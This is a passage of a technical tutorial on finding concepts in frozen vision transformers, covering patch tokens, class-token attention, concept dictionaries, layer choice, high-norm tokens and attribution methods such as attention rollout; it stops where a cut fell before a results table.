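# Finding concepts in a trained vision transformer from its patch embeddings and attention weights

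## What a vision transformer computes and what a concept is

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies images. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), mixes the vectors over many layers, and outputs a score for every class. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), making few changes to an architecture that other researchers had built for text. A person can't interpret the vectors by looking at them. Concept-based explanation methods group the vectors into recurring patterns that a person may recognise, such as petals or wheels, and measure how much each pattern matters to the prediction. Many of these methods work on a frozen classifier, which is a trained model whose weights they don't change.

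### One image, layer by layer

ViT-B/16, the "Base" size model with patches 16 pixels wide, splits a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, in a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix converts into a vector of 768 numbers. The two sizes match by coincidence. With 32-pixel patches, the input would have 3,072 values and the vector would still have 768. Dosovitskiy and colleagues call this vector a patch embedding. Many later papers use the same name for vectors from much deeper in the network, so "patch token" is a safer name for the vector that a transformer layer outputs for a patch.

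The model adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector, because nothing else would distinguish a patch in the corner from one in the middle. It also puts one extra vector, the class token (often written CLS), at the front of the sequence. The class token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the network. The full sequence has 197 tokens of 768 numbers each.

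Twelve layers follow, each with two steps. Self-attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network transforms each token separately. The model adds each step's output to its input, so a token's vector is a running sum of what the layers so far have contributed.

The attention step comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. ViT-B/16 runs it 12 times in parallel in every layer, in units called heads. Each head multiplies every token by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors of 768 / 12 = 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the head computes

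A = softmax(QKᵀ / √64), output = AV

The query is like a search in a library catalogue, the key is like the entry it is matched against, and the value is like the content that comes back. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key scores how well the two match, and dividing by √64 keeps the scores from growing with the number of dimensions in the vectors. The softmax turns token i's 197 scores into positive weights that add up to one. Token i then receives the weighted sum of all the values, and another matrix combines the results of the 12 heads.

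The class token's row of A contains its weights on the 196 patches. These weights are called the class-token attention and can be drawn as a 14 by 14 picture. An image produces 144 such rows, one per head per layer. If a patch has a weight of 0.2, its value is multiplied by 0.2 before being added to the sum. The weight does not show what the value contained or whether any later layer used it.

Because attention mixes information across patches, a deep patch token doesn't necessarily describe its own 16 by 16 pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers information. They found heads that span most of the image even in the lowest layers, and in the second half of the network most heads do. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, looked for the patch token most similar to the class token in images with a single labelled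 object. In a standard vision transformer, that patch lay inside the object's bounding box in only 42.7% of images. The figure was 68.4% for ResNet, a convolutional network (an older design that slides small filters over the image), with its averaged features used in place of the class token. They attribute the difference to training with one label per image, which lets the model store information about the object in the plentiful background patches. Whatever the cause, any picture that maps concepts onto patches can show a concept in the wrong part of the image.

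### Two ways of making the prediction

In the original design, the model normalises the class token after layer 12, and a final layer, the prediction head, turns the token's 768 numbers into class scores. The prediction head doesn't use the 196 final patch tokens, so replacing them all with zeros would not change any score. The patches affect the scores only through information already passed into the class token.

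Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, with a method they call LAD. They rebuilt the patch tokens of ViT-B/16 from concepts shortly before the end of the network, then deleted the concepts to see how far the prediction fell. The deletion score, where higher means a larger fall, was 0.02, compared with 0.902 for the same method on a convolutional network. They attribute the low score to the class token still holding information from the original pass and to the concepts being poorly localised on the transformer.

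The alternative is to average the patch tokens and apply the head to the average. With a linear head, the score for class c is

score_c = w_c · (z₁ + … + z₁₉₆)/196 + b_c = (w_c · z₁ + … + w_c · z₁₉₆)/196 + b_c

where z_j is the final token of patch j, w_c the head's weights for the class and b_c a constant. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per patch. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) uses this to draw a map of the evidence for a class with no additional training.

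The choice has little effect on accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first got very poor results from averaging, then found that the learning rate explained the whole difference. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found that the two heads performed about as well as each other and as a third, attention pooling, which combines the patch tokens in a final attention step. In *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* (2022), averaging was slightly more accurate, with 76.5% against 75.0% after 90 passes through the training data and 80.0% against 78.2% after 300.

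The choice between a class token and averaging does affect where the class information ends up. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) trained a separate linear classifier on each token of ViT-B/32. These classifiers performed very poorly in the class-token model, but in the averaging model they became much better towards the last layers. This is a little surprising because a standard model processes class and patch tokens identically throughout, as Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, point out. More recently, *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) combines the two designs by joining the class token to the average of the patch tokens and classifying from both. For SigLIP 2, which has no class token, it uses the output of attention pooling instead. Explaining a particular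 classifier therefore requires looking up its head first.

### A concept as a cluster, a direction or a distribution

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, say that a concept is hard to define precisely and instead list properties it should have. Its examples should mean something to a person and resemble one another, and the concept should matter to the prediction. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept very broadly, as any function that takes an input and returns a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). For a vision transformer, it helps to define a concept more narrowly, as a recurring pattern in patch tokens, which a person may be able to recognise. Methods store that pattern in three forms.

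A cluster is a group of tokens that lie close together. We can represent it by its centre, a vector of 768 numbers, and assign each new token to the cluster with the nearest centre. In the simplest version, each token gets exactly one concept. This is easy to interpret but crude, because a patch can be both yellow and ridged.

A direction is a vector v, and the dot product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in token z. One token can score highly on several concepts at once. Treating concepts as directions assumes that networks learn to represent meaningful properties as directions in the space of their internal vectors, which *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis.

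A distribution describes both a centre and how tokens spread around it. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) models each concept as a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, so distance from the centre counts for less along axes where the concept varies more. Each token gets a probability for each concept. However, a full covariance matrix in 768 dimensions has 295,296 separate entries to estimate.

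Measuring any of the three at all 196 positions of an image gives a concept map, a picture of how strongly one concept is present at each patch.

### Where the model looks and what it finds there

The more familiar kind of explanation is the heat map, also called a saliency or attribution map, which colours the pixels or patches that most influenced a prediction. It doesn't show which features of those regions mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of a bird species classifier whose heat maps usually highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. The maps therefore look nearly identical, and they don't show whether the classifier relied on colour, texture or the shape of a part.

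Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested what people learn from such heat maps in a case with a known answer. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written into each picture, then tested each network on pictures without words to establish whether it relied on the photograph or the word. Fifty people studied the heat maps and rated how important the photograph and the word were to the network. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The test covered only two kinds of heat map and predates vision transformers, so the exact figure is weak evidence today. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports a less negative result from user tests, in which heat maps were enough to expose a bias in simple settings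 but were of little use in complex ones.

### From TCAV to ACE

Kim and colleagues proposed concepts as the remedy. Their method is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. A user collects pictures of a concept, say striped things, plus some random pictures, and runs both sets through the trained network. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations (the numbers a layer outputs) at one chosen layer. The vector perpendicular to its dividing boundary is the concept activation vector v. For an image x of a zebra, the method computes

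S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activation and h maps it to the zebra score. S is positive if a small push in the striped direction raises the score, and the TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which it does. Since even random pictures produce some vector, the procedure repeats the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discards concepts whose scores are not consistent. Stripes turned out to matter for zebras, as one would hope, and the concept "female" for the class "apron".

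TCAV can only test concepts that a person has already chosen. Ghorbani and colleagues removed that limit with ACE, the first widely known method to discover visual concepts automatically. ACE takes images of one class (50 were enough), cuts each into segments at three levels of fineness, resizes every segment and feeds it to the network. It then clusters the resulting activations, removes outliers, and gives each cluster a TCAV score. In a test where 30 people had to spot the odd picture out of six, they were correct 99% of the time for discovered concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones. They agreed less on what to call the concepts, with 56% on average choosing the most common word or a synonym. For the basketball class, the players' jerseys mattered more to the network's prediction than the ball. Of 50 training images the researchers inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

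Both methods were developed on convolutional networks. ACE's cutting and resizing are unnecessary in a vision transformer, which already computes a separate vector for every patch.

### What "without retraining" can mean

The phrase covers three promises, and a method can keep one while breaking another.

The weakest guarantee is that the classifier's weights stay fixed. Kim and colleagues made this a design goal called "plug-in readiness", and ACE and LAD also leave the weights fixed.

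A stricter promise is that nobody puts a new prediction head in place of the old one. A method can leave the image encoder untouched and still train a fresh head that predicts from concepts, as some models built to be interpretable do. Akash and colleagues object that the model under explanation is then no longer the deployed one, and the objection seems right to the extent that the two heads can disagree. Keeping the old head does not remove the gap entirely, though. Many discovery methods rebuild the internal vectors from concepts and pass the rebuilt version through the original head. Kůr and colleagues stress that the contributions such a method assigns to its concepts describe the rebuilt prediction, which may differ from the original. They also prove a limit on the difference:

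prediction error ≤ L × reconstruction error

Both errors are root-mean-square averages over images, and L is the most the head's output can change per unit change in its input. Good reconstruction therefore guarantees a faithful prediction only if L is not too large.

The strictest requirement is that a method fit nothing separately for each class. ACE does not meet it, and neither does LAD, which learns a separate set of concepts for every class. *ConSim* (2025) notes that many concept methods for classification work class by class, and instead fits one set of concepts for all classes. Wang and colleagues do the same for vision transformers. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn one large set of patterns, are also usually fitted once for all classes.

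Comparing classes is a better reason to insist on this last promise than saving computing time. If "wheel" is one vector for the class "ambulance" and another for "police van", we can't directly tell whether the classifier uses the same evidence for both, and we have to choose a class before we can begin an explanation. Computing time is a poor reason because fitting concepts separately for each class is already fast. Akash and colleagues report that this takes LAD 0.03 seconds per class on one graphics card, compared with 0.5 seconds for CRAFT and 2.6 seconds for FACE, two older methods. LAD's preparation is slower, at about 21 seconds per class, but it is only done once. It would come to about six hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard image collection.

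### The fitting stage and the inference stage

Even a method that meets all three conditions usually has to learn a concept dictionary, which is the whole set of clusters, directions or distributions. In the fitting stage, the method runs many images through the frozen classifier, stores the patch tokens, and learns the dictionary from them. In the inference stage, the dictionary is also fixed, and the method only works out how strongly each concept is present in a new image.

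ICE, a method from 2021 that Kůr and colleagues use as a worked example, shows the division clearly. It was designed for convolutional networks, but the arithmetic carries over to any table of non-negative vectors. Stack the vectors from all positions of n images into a matrix Z, one row per position. Fitting looks for a dictionary U, with one row per concept, and a table of coefficients H, both free of negative numbers, such that

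Z ≈ HᵀU

with the smallest possible squared error. For a new image ICE keeps U and solves only for the coefficients, one for each concept at each position. Those coefficients are the concept maps. Wang and colleagues draw the same line: their learning stage estimates the means and covariances that all images share, and their inference stage estimates how much of each concept a given image and each of its patches contain.

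Some explanations need no fitting. One is the class map from an averaging head, but it is a heat map and contains no concepts. Kůr and colleagues describe another, which treats the network's existing units as the concepts and compares their responses with images in which people have marked where each concept appears. This requires annotation instead of fitting. TCAV fits only a linear classifier per concept, but also needs a person to supply the examples.

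The images chosen for the fitting stage and, in most methods, the chosen number of concepts also limit what an explanation can contain. A pattern that was rare or absent in those images will probably have no entry of its own, so the inference stage will either describe it with the closest entries or leave it out.

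## Choosing the layer and the tokens to read

Each of ViT-B/16's twelve layers computes a query, a key and a value for every patch and outputs a new version of the patch's token. Finding concepts starts with choosing which of these vectors to group, and this choice largely determines whether the concepts are colours, object parts or whole classes. In some models, a few patch tokens no longer describe their own patch and need separate treatment.

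### Colours early, objects late

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled the neurons of four vision transformers layer by layer in *From Colors to Classes*. All four models had 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. One learned from class labels, CLIP from images paired with captions, and DINOv2 and MAE from images alone. A neuron is one of the 768 outputs of the small network at the end of each layer. The researchers ran 113,305 images through each model, noted which images activated each neuron most, and used a labelling tool to find the word that best fitted those images among the 20,000 most common English words. They kept only neurons whose label fitted better than the average for the layer, about 310 to 330 per layer.

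Colours were the largest category in the first layer, where 19 neurons in the label-trained model had the label "green". They had almost disappeared by the last layer. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different labels per layer roughly doubled, from under 100, mainly because neurons in late layers rarely shared a label. A convolutional network showed the same order, which is less surprising because its early layers can only process small areas, whereas a transformer can combine distant patches from the first layer.

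The mix of concepts also depended on how a model was trained. About a quarter of CLIP's late neurons had labels for activities such as golf or cooking, possibly because these activities appear in its training captions. Almost half of the middle-layer neurons in MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, had labels for textures. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained three of the models further to classify blood cells, the share of neurons labelled with colours and textures rose. The best layer for a given kind of concept may therefore differ between a general classifier and a specialised one.

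These results cover single neurons, and the selection left out more than half of them. They also describe what each layer adds to a token, not everything it contains. For instance, last-layer tokens still carry colour information. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained a network to rebuild photographs from the last-layer patch tokens of frozen image encoders, then found a single matrix that swapped red and blue in the rebuilt picture when applied to every patch token. A clustering method could still miss colour in the last layer, because it groups tokens by their largest differences, and late in the network those probably concern objects.

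### Why the last layer can be a poor choice

If the prediction head uses only the class token, the patch tokens from layer 12 don't affect any class score. Writing z for one of them, we get

∂loss/∂z = 0

so training never corrected these tokens. They aren't random, since each one is its layer-11 version plus whatever layer 12 added. But layer 12 learned its weights by updating the class token, and nothing in training required the same weights to do anything sensible to a patch. For the same reason, we could never show that the classifier uses a concept found in these tokens. For such a model the usual choice is the layer before, which is the last place where patch tokens can still influence the prediction.

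The problem doesn't arise when the head averages the patch tokens or combines them by attention pooling. It also doesn't arise for DINOv2, which has an additional training loss that makes patch tokens predict the content of hidden patches. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) tested how much local information last-layer tokens hold by training a linear model to predict a patch's position in the image from its token. For ordinary tokens, the linear model was right 45% of the time with the largest DINOv2 and 28% with the smallest, compared with 7.5% for a label-trained model (DeiT3-M) and 6.8% for OpenCLIP-B, an open version of CLIP. The researchers attribute the difference to the additional loss.

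### Keys or full tokens

The keys in layer 12 are linear projections of the layer-11 tokens. Training shapes these keys because the model compares the class token's query with them.

In 2021 a research team compared keys, queries, values and tokens as descriptions of a patch, using DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, which also learns without labels. When the task was to find the object that several photographs have in common, the overlap between the area found and the true area was 79.5% with keys, 72.7% with queries, 69.2% with tokens and 49.2% with values. Keys were less sensitive to background clutter. The gap between keys and tokens was much smaller when the task was to match points, such as a tail or an ear, between two photographs. In the tenth layer, keys matched 52.3% of points correctly and tokens matched 50.1%. In the last layer, keys matched 47.1% and tokens 46.1%.

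Matching worked better in the tenth layer because positional bias, the tendency of a patch's vector to reflect the patch's location as well as its content, was weaker there. In the earliest layers the vectors grouped mainly by location, in the middle layers they reflected both location and content, and towards the end they reflected mainly content. Some positional information helps to tell one point on a tail from another, but it mostly gets in the way of finding concepts, since a dictionary fitted to an early layer would contain entries such as "upper left corner". Keys and queries had more positional bias than tokens and values in the middle layers, so the advantage of keys is most reliable late in the network.

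The same team showed that clustering keys can find object parts. They pooled the keys of all patches from all images and clustered them with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. A cluster then received a vote from each image in which its patches had high average class-token attention. Clusters with enough votes counted as foreground, and a second round of k-means on the foreground patches alone produced the parts. On 1,500 photographs of animal faces, with ten parts, the ears of different species ended up in one cluster and the foreheads in another. On bird photographs, landmark positions predicted from the parts had errors of 14.7 to 19.6 on three test sets, compared with about 22 for an older method that factorised the features of a convolutional network.

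These results may not carry over to an ordinary classifier. In a plot of last-layer keys from 50 animal photographs, DINO's keys grouped by body part across species, while those of a label-trained vision transformer grouped by species regardless of part. The sample was small and the grouping was judged by eye, but it suggests that the last-layer keys of a label-trained model may yield concepts like "cow" and "horse" rather than "ear" and "leg", and that an earlier layer is worth trying.

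Keys are also less useful than full tokens for explaining predictions. To test a concept, we usually alter vectors and put them back into the classifier. Altering a patch's key changes only how much attention the patch receives, while altering its token changes everything the later layers compute from it. Full tokens are therefore the better default, but keys work well when the aim is only to divide a picture into parts.

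### Combining several depths

NAVE, a method by Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, avoids choosing a single depth. It works on frozen convolutional networks and vision transformers, in five steps:

1. Run a batch of images through the network and store the outputs of the selected blocks (layers or groups of layers).
2. Enlarge the coarser outputs to the grid of the earliest selected block, so that every position has one vector from each depth.
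3. Divide each vector by its length, then scale it down according to its number of channels, so that wide blocks don't dominate.
4. Join the vectors at each position into one long vector.
5. Cluster the long vectors with k-means and colour each position by its cluster.

NAVE does not change the classifier. By default, it fits a separate k-means model for each class and then merges all the cluster centres.

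In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, combining the last two blocks worked better than using the last block alone. Boubekki and colleagues trained a separate classifier using only the share of each image's area that each cluster covered. On photographs of 200 bird species, its accuracy was 66.0% with the last two blocks, 61.6% with the last block alone and 54.6% with the last three, compared with 56.8% for the network itself. They also measured how often the box around a cluster overlapped the box around a real object by more than half. On the VOC07 photographs, the scores were 63.5% with two blocks, 59.7% with one and 60.5% with three. These scores are optimistic because the test uses the correct answer to pick the best cluster for each image.

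For vision transformers, the researchers recommend using the last block alone. Combining blocks helps less than in a convolutional network, where the early blocks have a finer grid, because all layers of a transformer have the same grid. The recommendation seems to conflict with the argument against last-layer patch tokens, and the results are mixed. On the same localisation test, the last block of a small label-trained transformer, ViT-S/16, scored 68.7%, which is better than ResNet-50. The larger ViT-B/16 scored 44.1%, slightly below a network with random weights (45.2%). The researchers suspect that the larger model splits objects into pieces too small to be meaningful. Poorly shaped last-layer tokens could also be responsible, although that wouldn't explain why the small model did so well. All the transformer scores are for the last block, so they don't show whether an earlier block of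 ViT-B/16 would have done better.

### High-norm tokens

Some patch tokens have a much larger norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) than the rest. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found such tokens in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, which is trained with labels. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of tokens had norms roughly ten times those of the others. These tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

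These high-norm tokens have lost much of their local information. A linear model identified a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm one. High-norm tokens do, however, carry a lot of information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues trained a classifier to name aircraft models from a single token. It was right 17.1% of the time with an ordinary patch token, 79.1% with a high-norm token and 87.3% with the class token. They interpret this to mean that large, well-trained models reuse uninformative patches to store global information.

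This can badly distort a concept dictionary. K-means and most factorisation methods minimise squared error, which gives long vectors a great deal of influence. If 2% of tokens are ten times as long as the rest, their share of the total squared length is

(0.02 × 10²) / (0.02 × 10² + 0.98) ≈ 67%

The fitting stage will therefore tend to assign clusters to these tokens. Such a cluster is a false concept, made up of scattered sky or wall patches with nothing visible in common. It may look important because the tokens contain information about the class.

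Boubekki and colleagues saw such patches in their DINOv2 maps, sometimes as a separate cluster and sometimes merged with part of the scene. They concluded that the artefacts stay in the background and leave the concepts of objects intact, because versions of DINOv2 trained to avoid them localised objects about equally well (66.5% against 66.0% for the small model). This is weak evidence because the score counts only the best cluster in each image, so a false cluster in the background can't lower it. The test also used the small and base sizes of DINOv2, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found hardly any high-norm tokens.

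You can detect high-norm tokens by plotting the lengths of the patch tokens from many images. For the largest DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues saw two separate humps and put the cutoff at 150, which 2.37% of tokens exceeded. The right cutoff differs between models. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead flagged the longest 2% of tokens in each model, which is convenient but flags 2% even when a model has no abnormal tokens. In the smallest DINOv2, the flagged tokens were barely better than others at predicting the image's class (57.0% against 55.6%). In DeiT3-M the gap was much larger (79.0% against 69.2%). Model size doesn't reliably predict token length, since OpenCLIP-B had longer tokens than the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

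Both teams measured token norms before the normalisation step that follows the last layer, because that step gives all tokens a similar scale and hides the outliers. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that the highest-norm tokens in DINOv2-L already shrink in the last layer, and they measured one layer earlier. This shrinkage may explain why Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches in the same model with extreme class-token attention but ordinary norms. In any case, a bright spot in an attention map doesn't prove that a token has a high norm.

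### Remedies, with and without retraining

Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the output. A model trained this way stores its global information in the registers, and the high-norm patch tokens disappear. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation. On a test of finding objects without labels, DINOv2 improved from 35.3% to 55.4% and DeiT-III from 11.7% to 27.1%, while OpenCLIP got slightly worse. But this kind of register requires training the model from scratch, so it can't help explain an existing classifier. Shi and colleagues found that background patches still resemble the class token even with registers, and their own remedy also requires new training.

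Jiang and colleagues added a register to already trained models. They located the high-norm tokens in a set of images, then looked for neurons in earlier layers that were consistently very active at those positions. Ten neurons were enough for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and 45 for DINOv2-L. They also added one extra token, initially all zeros, to the input. When the model runs, the method copies each of these neurons' highest activation to the extra token and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norms now appear in the extra token instead of the image tokens.

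With this change, DINOv2-L's score for finding objects rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version with trained registers. OpenCLIP barely changed on that test, and its ImageNet accuracy without task-specific training stayed at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off instead reduced that accuracy to 55.6%, so it depends on the stored information being kept somewhere in the model.

Test-time registers change a model's computation without changing its weights. Predictions on individual images can change even if average accuracy stays the same, so anyone using test-time registers to explain a classifier should compare its class scores with and without them.

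The least invasive remedy is to leave high-norm tokens out of the fitting stage, which doesn't affect the classifier. It leaves a few gaps in the concept maps, at patches whose tokens held little information about their own location. Reading the values instead of the tokens may also work for OpenCLIP, where Darcet and colleagues saw no artefacts in the values, but values did worst in the DINO comparison.

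Scaling every token to length one is another option that leaves the classifier unchanged. Allakhverdov and colleagues did this to suppress outliers, accepting that it discards any information in the length. Scaling is only a partial remedy because it keeps each token's direction. The neurons that Jiang and colleagues identified produce large values in the same few dimensions, so the scaled outliers probably still point in similar directions and could form their own cluster. For ordinary tokens, the benefit of scaling seems modest. In NAVE's tests on ResNet-50 with two blocks, it raised classification accuracy on one dataset from 88.3% to 90.0% and made no real difference to localisation.

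### A short procedure

1. **Layer.** Look up the prediction head. If it uses only the class token, start with the patch tokens from the second-to-last layer. If it averages or pools the patch tokens, start with the last layer. Fit a small trial dictionary there and one or two layers earlier. Move earlier if the clusters follow whole classes or miss textures that matter, and later if a concept keeps appearing in the same corner of unrelated pictures.
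2. **Token type.** Use full tokens if the concepts will go back into the classifier for testing. Try late-layer keys if the aim is only to segment images into parts.
3. **Outliers.** Plot token lengths for a few thousand images, before the final normalisation. If there is a separate group of long tokens, set the cutoff in the gap, leave those tokens out of the fit and mark their patches as blank in the concept maps. Consider a test-time register if the blanks cover something important.
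4. **Normalisation.** For clustering, divide the remaining tokens by their length. Store the lengths, so that tokens rebuilt from concepts can return to the classifier at their original scale.

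## Finding which patches the prediction depends on

In a photograph of a bird, 40 of the 196 patches might show the bird and the rest sky and branches. A concept dictionary fitted to all the tokens will describe the sky in as much detail as the bird, whether or not the classifier uses it. If we know which patches the prediction depends on, we can leave the others out of the fitting stage or give them less weight. PACE, the method of Wang and colleagues, does this with attention. Removing each patch in turn would take 196 extra runs of the classifier per image. Other signals need only one or two passes through the network, but they can contradict each other.

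### Class-token attention

The signal that takes the least compute is the class token's attention in the last layer, which we get from a single run of the classifier. We average the class token's attention weights over the heads, drop the weight it gives to itself, and rescale the rest to add up to one.

An attention map shows only the weight a_j on each patch j, but the class token receives a_j v_j, the weight times the patch's value vector. Suppose patch 1 has a weight of 0.6 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2. Let g be the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the attention output, so that g · v_j measures how much patch j's value vector raises the score per unit of attention weight. If g · v₁ = 0.1 and g · v₂ = 1.5, patch 2 contributes about 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 to the score, five times patch 1's contribution of about 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, even though it has a third of the weight.

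The map is also the same for every class, because the model computes its attention weights before any class score. A photograph of a cat and a dog gets one map, so the map can't show which patches contribute to the "cat" score.

In *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, Brocki and Chung (2023) compared attention with the effect of removing patches. They trained a linear classifier on the class token of a frozen DINO model, removed one patch token at a time before the first layer, and recorded the change in the class score. This change had a correlation of only 0.10 with last-layer attention. Removing single patches is an imperfect test because a neighbouring patch can often make up for the missing one, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a low correlation.

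Attention may also be a worse guide in the last layer than in earlier ones. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (Im, Kim and colleagues, 2026) plots attention for every layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small model trained with labels. The weights were noisy in the early layers, concentrated on the object in the middle layers, and shifted towards parts of the background in the last ones. By then each token contains information from many others, so a large weight on a background token may reflect content that came from the object.

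### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to trace that content back to the patches it came from. It needs the attention matrices from all layers, but still only one run of the classifier. If A_l is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, then

R_l = ½(A_l + I) R_{l−1}, with R₀ = I

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which keeps each token's vector and adds the layer's output to it. The class token's row of the final R is the map.

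Take a class token, two patches and two layers, with these weights in layer 1:

| Token | Weights on class token, patch 1, patch 2 | After adding I and halving |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Patch 1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| Patch 2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |

In layer 2 the class token's weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its row of the rollout is then

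0.6 × (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) + 0.1 × (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) + 0.3 × (0.05, 0.40, 0.55) = (0.505, 0.260, 0.235)

In the last layer, patch 2 gets three times as much attention as patch 1. Under attention rollout, patch 1 scores slightly higher than patch 2, because patch 2 attended heavily to patch 1 in layer 1.

Rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the small network in each layer. The factor of ½ gives attention and the residual connection equal weight in every layer, but nobody has measured whether they matter equally in the model at hand. Since every number in the product is positive or zero, rollout can't show evidence against a class.

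Rollout can't show evidence for a particular class either. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, measured how much a map changes between the predicted class and the runner-up. Rollout scored 0.000 for all four model sizes because its formula doesn't involve the class.

Im and colleagues computed a shortened rollout for DeiT-Tiny by multiplying only the attention matrices from layers 7 to 12, which excludes the noisy early layers. They used the resulting map to choose which parts of an image to send to a much larger classifier. The shortened rollout preserved more of that classifier's accuracy than either last-layer attention or the full rollout. However, the test measured which patches were useful to the larger model, and these aren't necessarily the ones DeiT-Tiny used.

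### Adding the gradient of the class score

Gradient-weighted attention also needs a backward pass, which computes how the score of one class responds to small changes inside the network. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score s_c with respect to that weight. Because a head's output is the sum of all a_j v_j,

a_j × ∂s_c/∂a_j = a_j (g · v_j)

This is the quantity from the zebra example, so the gradient depends on both the value vector and the class. The product estimates the effect of a small change in the attention weight, so it may not accurately predict what happens when the patch is removed. It also leaves out the patch's influence on the attention weights themselves.

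How a method uses the gradient makes a large difference to its class sensitivity. Jo and colleagues measured a class sensitivity of 0.000 for GMAR, which uses gradients only to decide how much each attention head counts in the rollout. Their own method, DAP, multiplies the weight between two tokens by a gradient-based relevance score for each token, and its class sensitivity was between 0.25 and 0.39.

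Brocki and Chung apply the gradient to the tokens instead of the attention weights. Their method, CDAM, gives patch j the score

S_j = Σ_k T_jk × ∂s_c/∂T_jk

where T_jk is the k-th number of the patch's token as it enters the last attention step, after normalisation. The correlation with the effect of removing patches was 0.44, and patches can have negative scores. This was the best result in their comparison, although it comes from the method's own developers and a single model. CDAM also suits concept discovery in class-token models, because it scores the second-to-last layer's tokens, which are the ones we would normally group into concepts.

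### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts with the class score and works backwards to the image, dividing the relevance at each operation among that operation's inputs. If two inputs contributed 6 and 4 to a unit's output of 10, the first receives 60% of the unit's relevance. In principle, the total relevance stays the same throughout.

Attention complicates relevance propagation because it multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both depend on the image. AttnLRP, a method from 2024, assigns half of the relevance to each. It replaces the softmax with a linear approximation to pass the weights' half on to the queries and keys. A patch therefore receives relevance both for the content it supplied and for its effect on the attention weights, which gradient-weighted attention omits. But the even split is a convention, and other splits would also preserve the total relevance.

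An earlier method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combines relevance propagation with attention gradients. Brocki and Chung tested this kind of relevance propagation and found that its scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the effect of removing patches. Its maps still resembled plain attention (correlation 0.75), and it tended to give small positive scores to patches that counted against the class.

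Jo and colleagues compared Chefer's method with rollout by deleting the patches each method ranked highest and measuring the classifier's remaining confidence, where lower is better. Chefer's method, the more elaborate of the two, did better on ViT-B (0.309 against 0.397) but worse on the larger ViT-L (0.609 against 0.564), so it is not a safe choice for every model.

Scores like these also depend on what replaces the deleted patches. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used four networks to classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They explained a small vision transformer by rollout and the other three networks by a gradient method. When they filled the deleted areas with zeros, the transformer scored 0.211 and the others scored 0.432 to 0.525. When they blurred the areas instead, the order reversed.

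### A controlled comparison

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight pretrained networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images with outlined objects. It tested rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16, because none of the other networks has a class token that attends to all patches. It did not test gradient-weighted attention.

These are some of their results for ViT-B/16:

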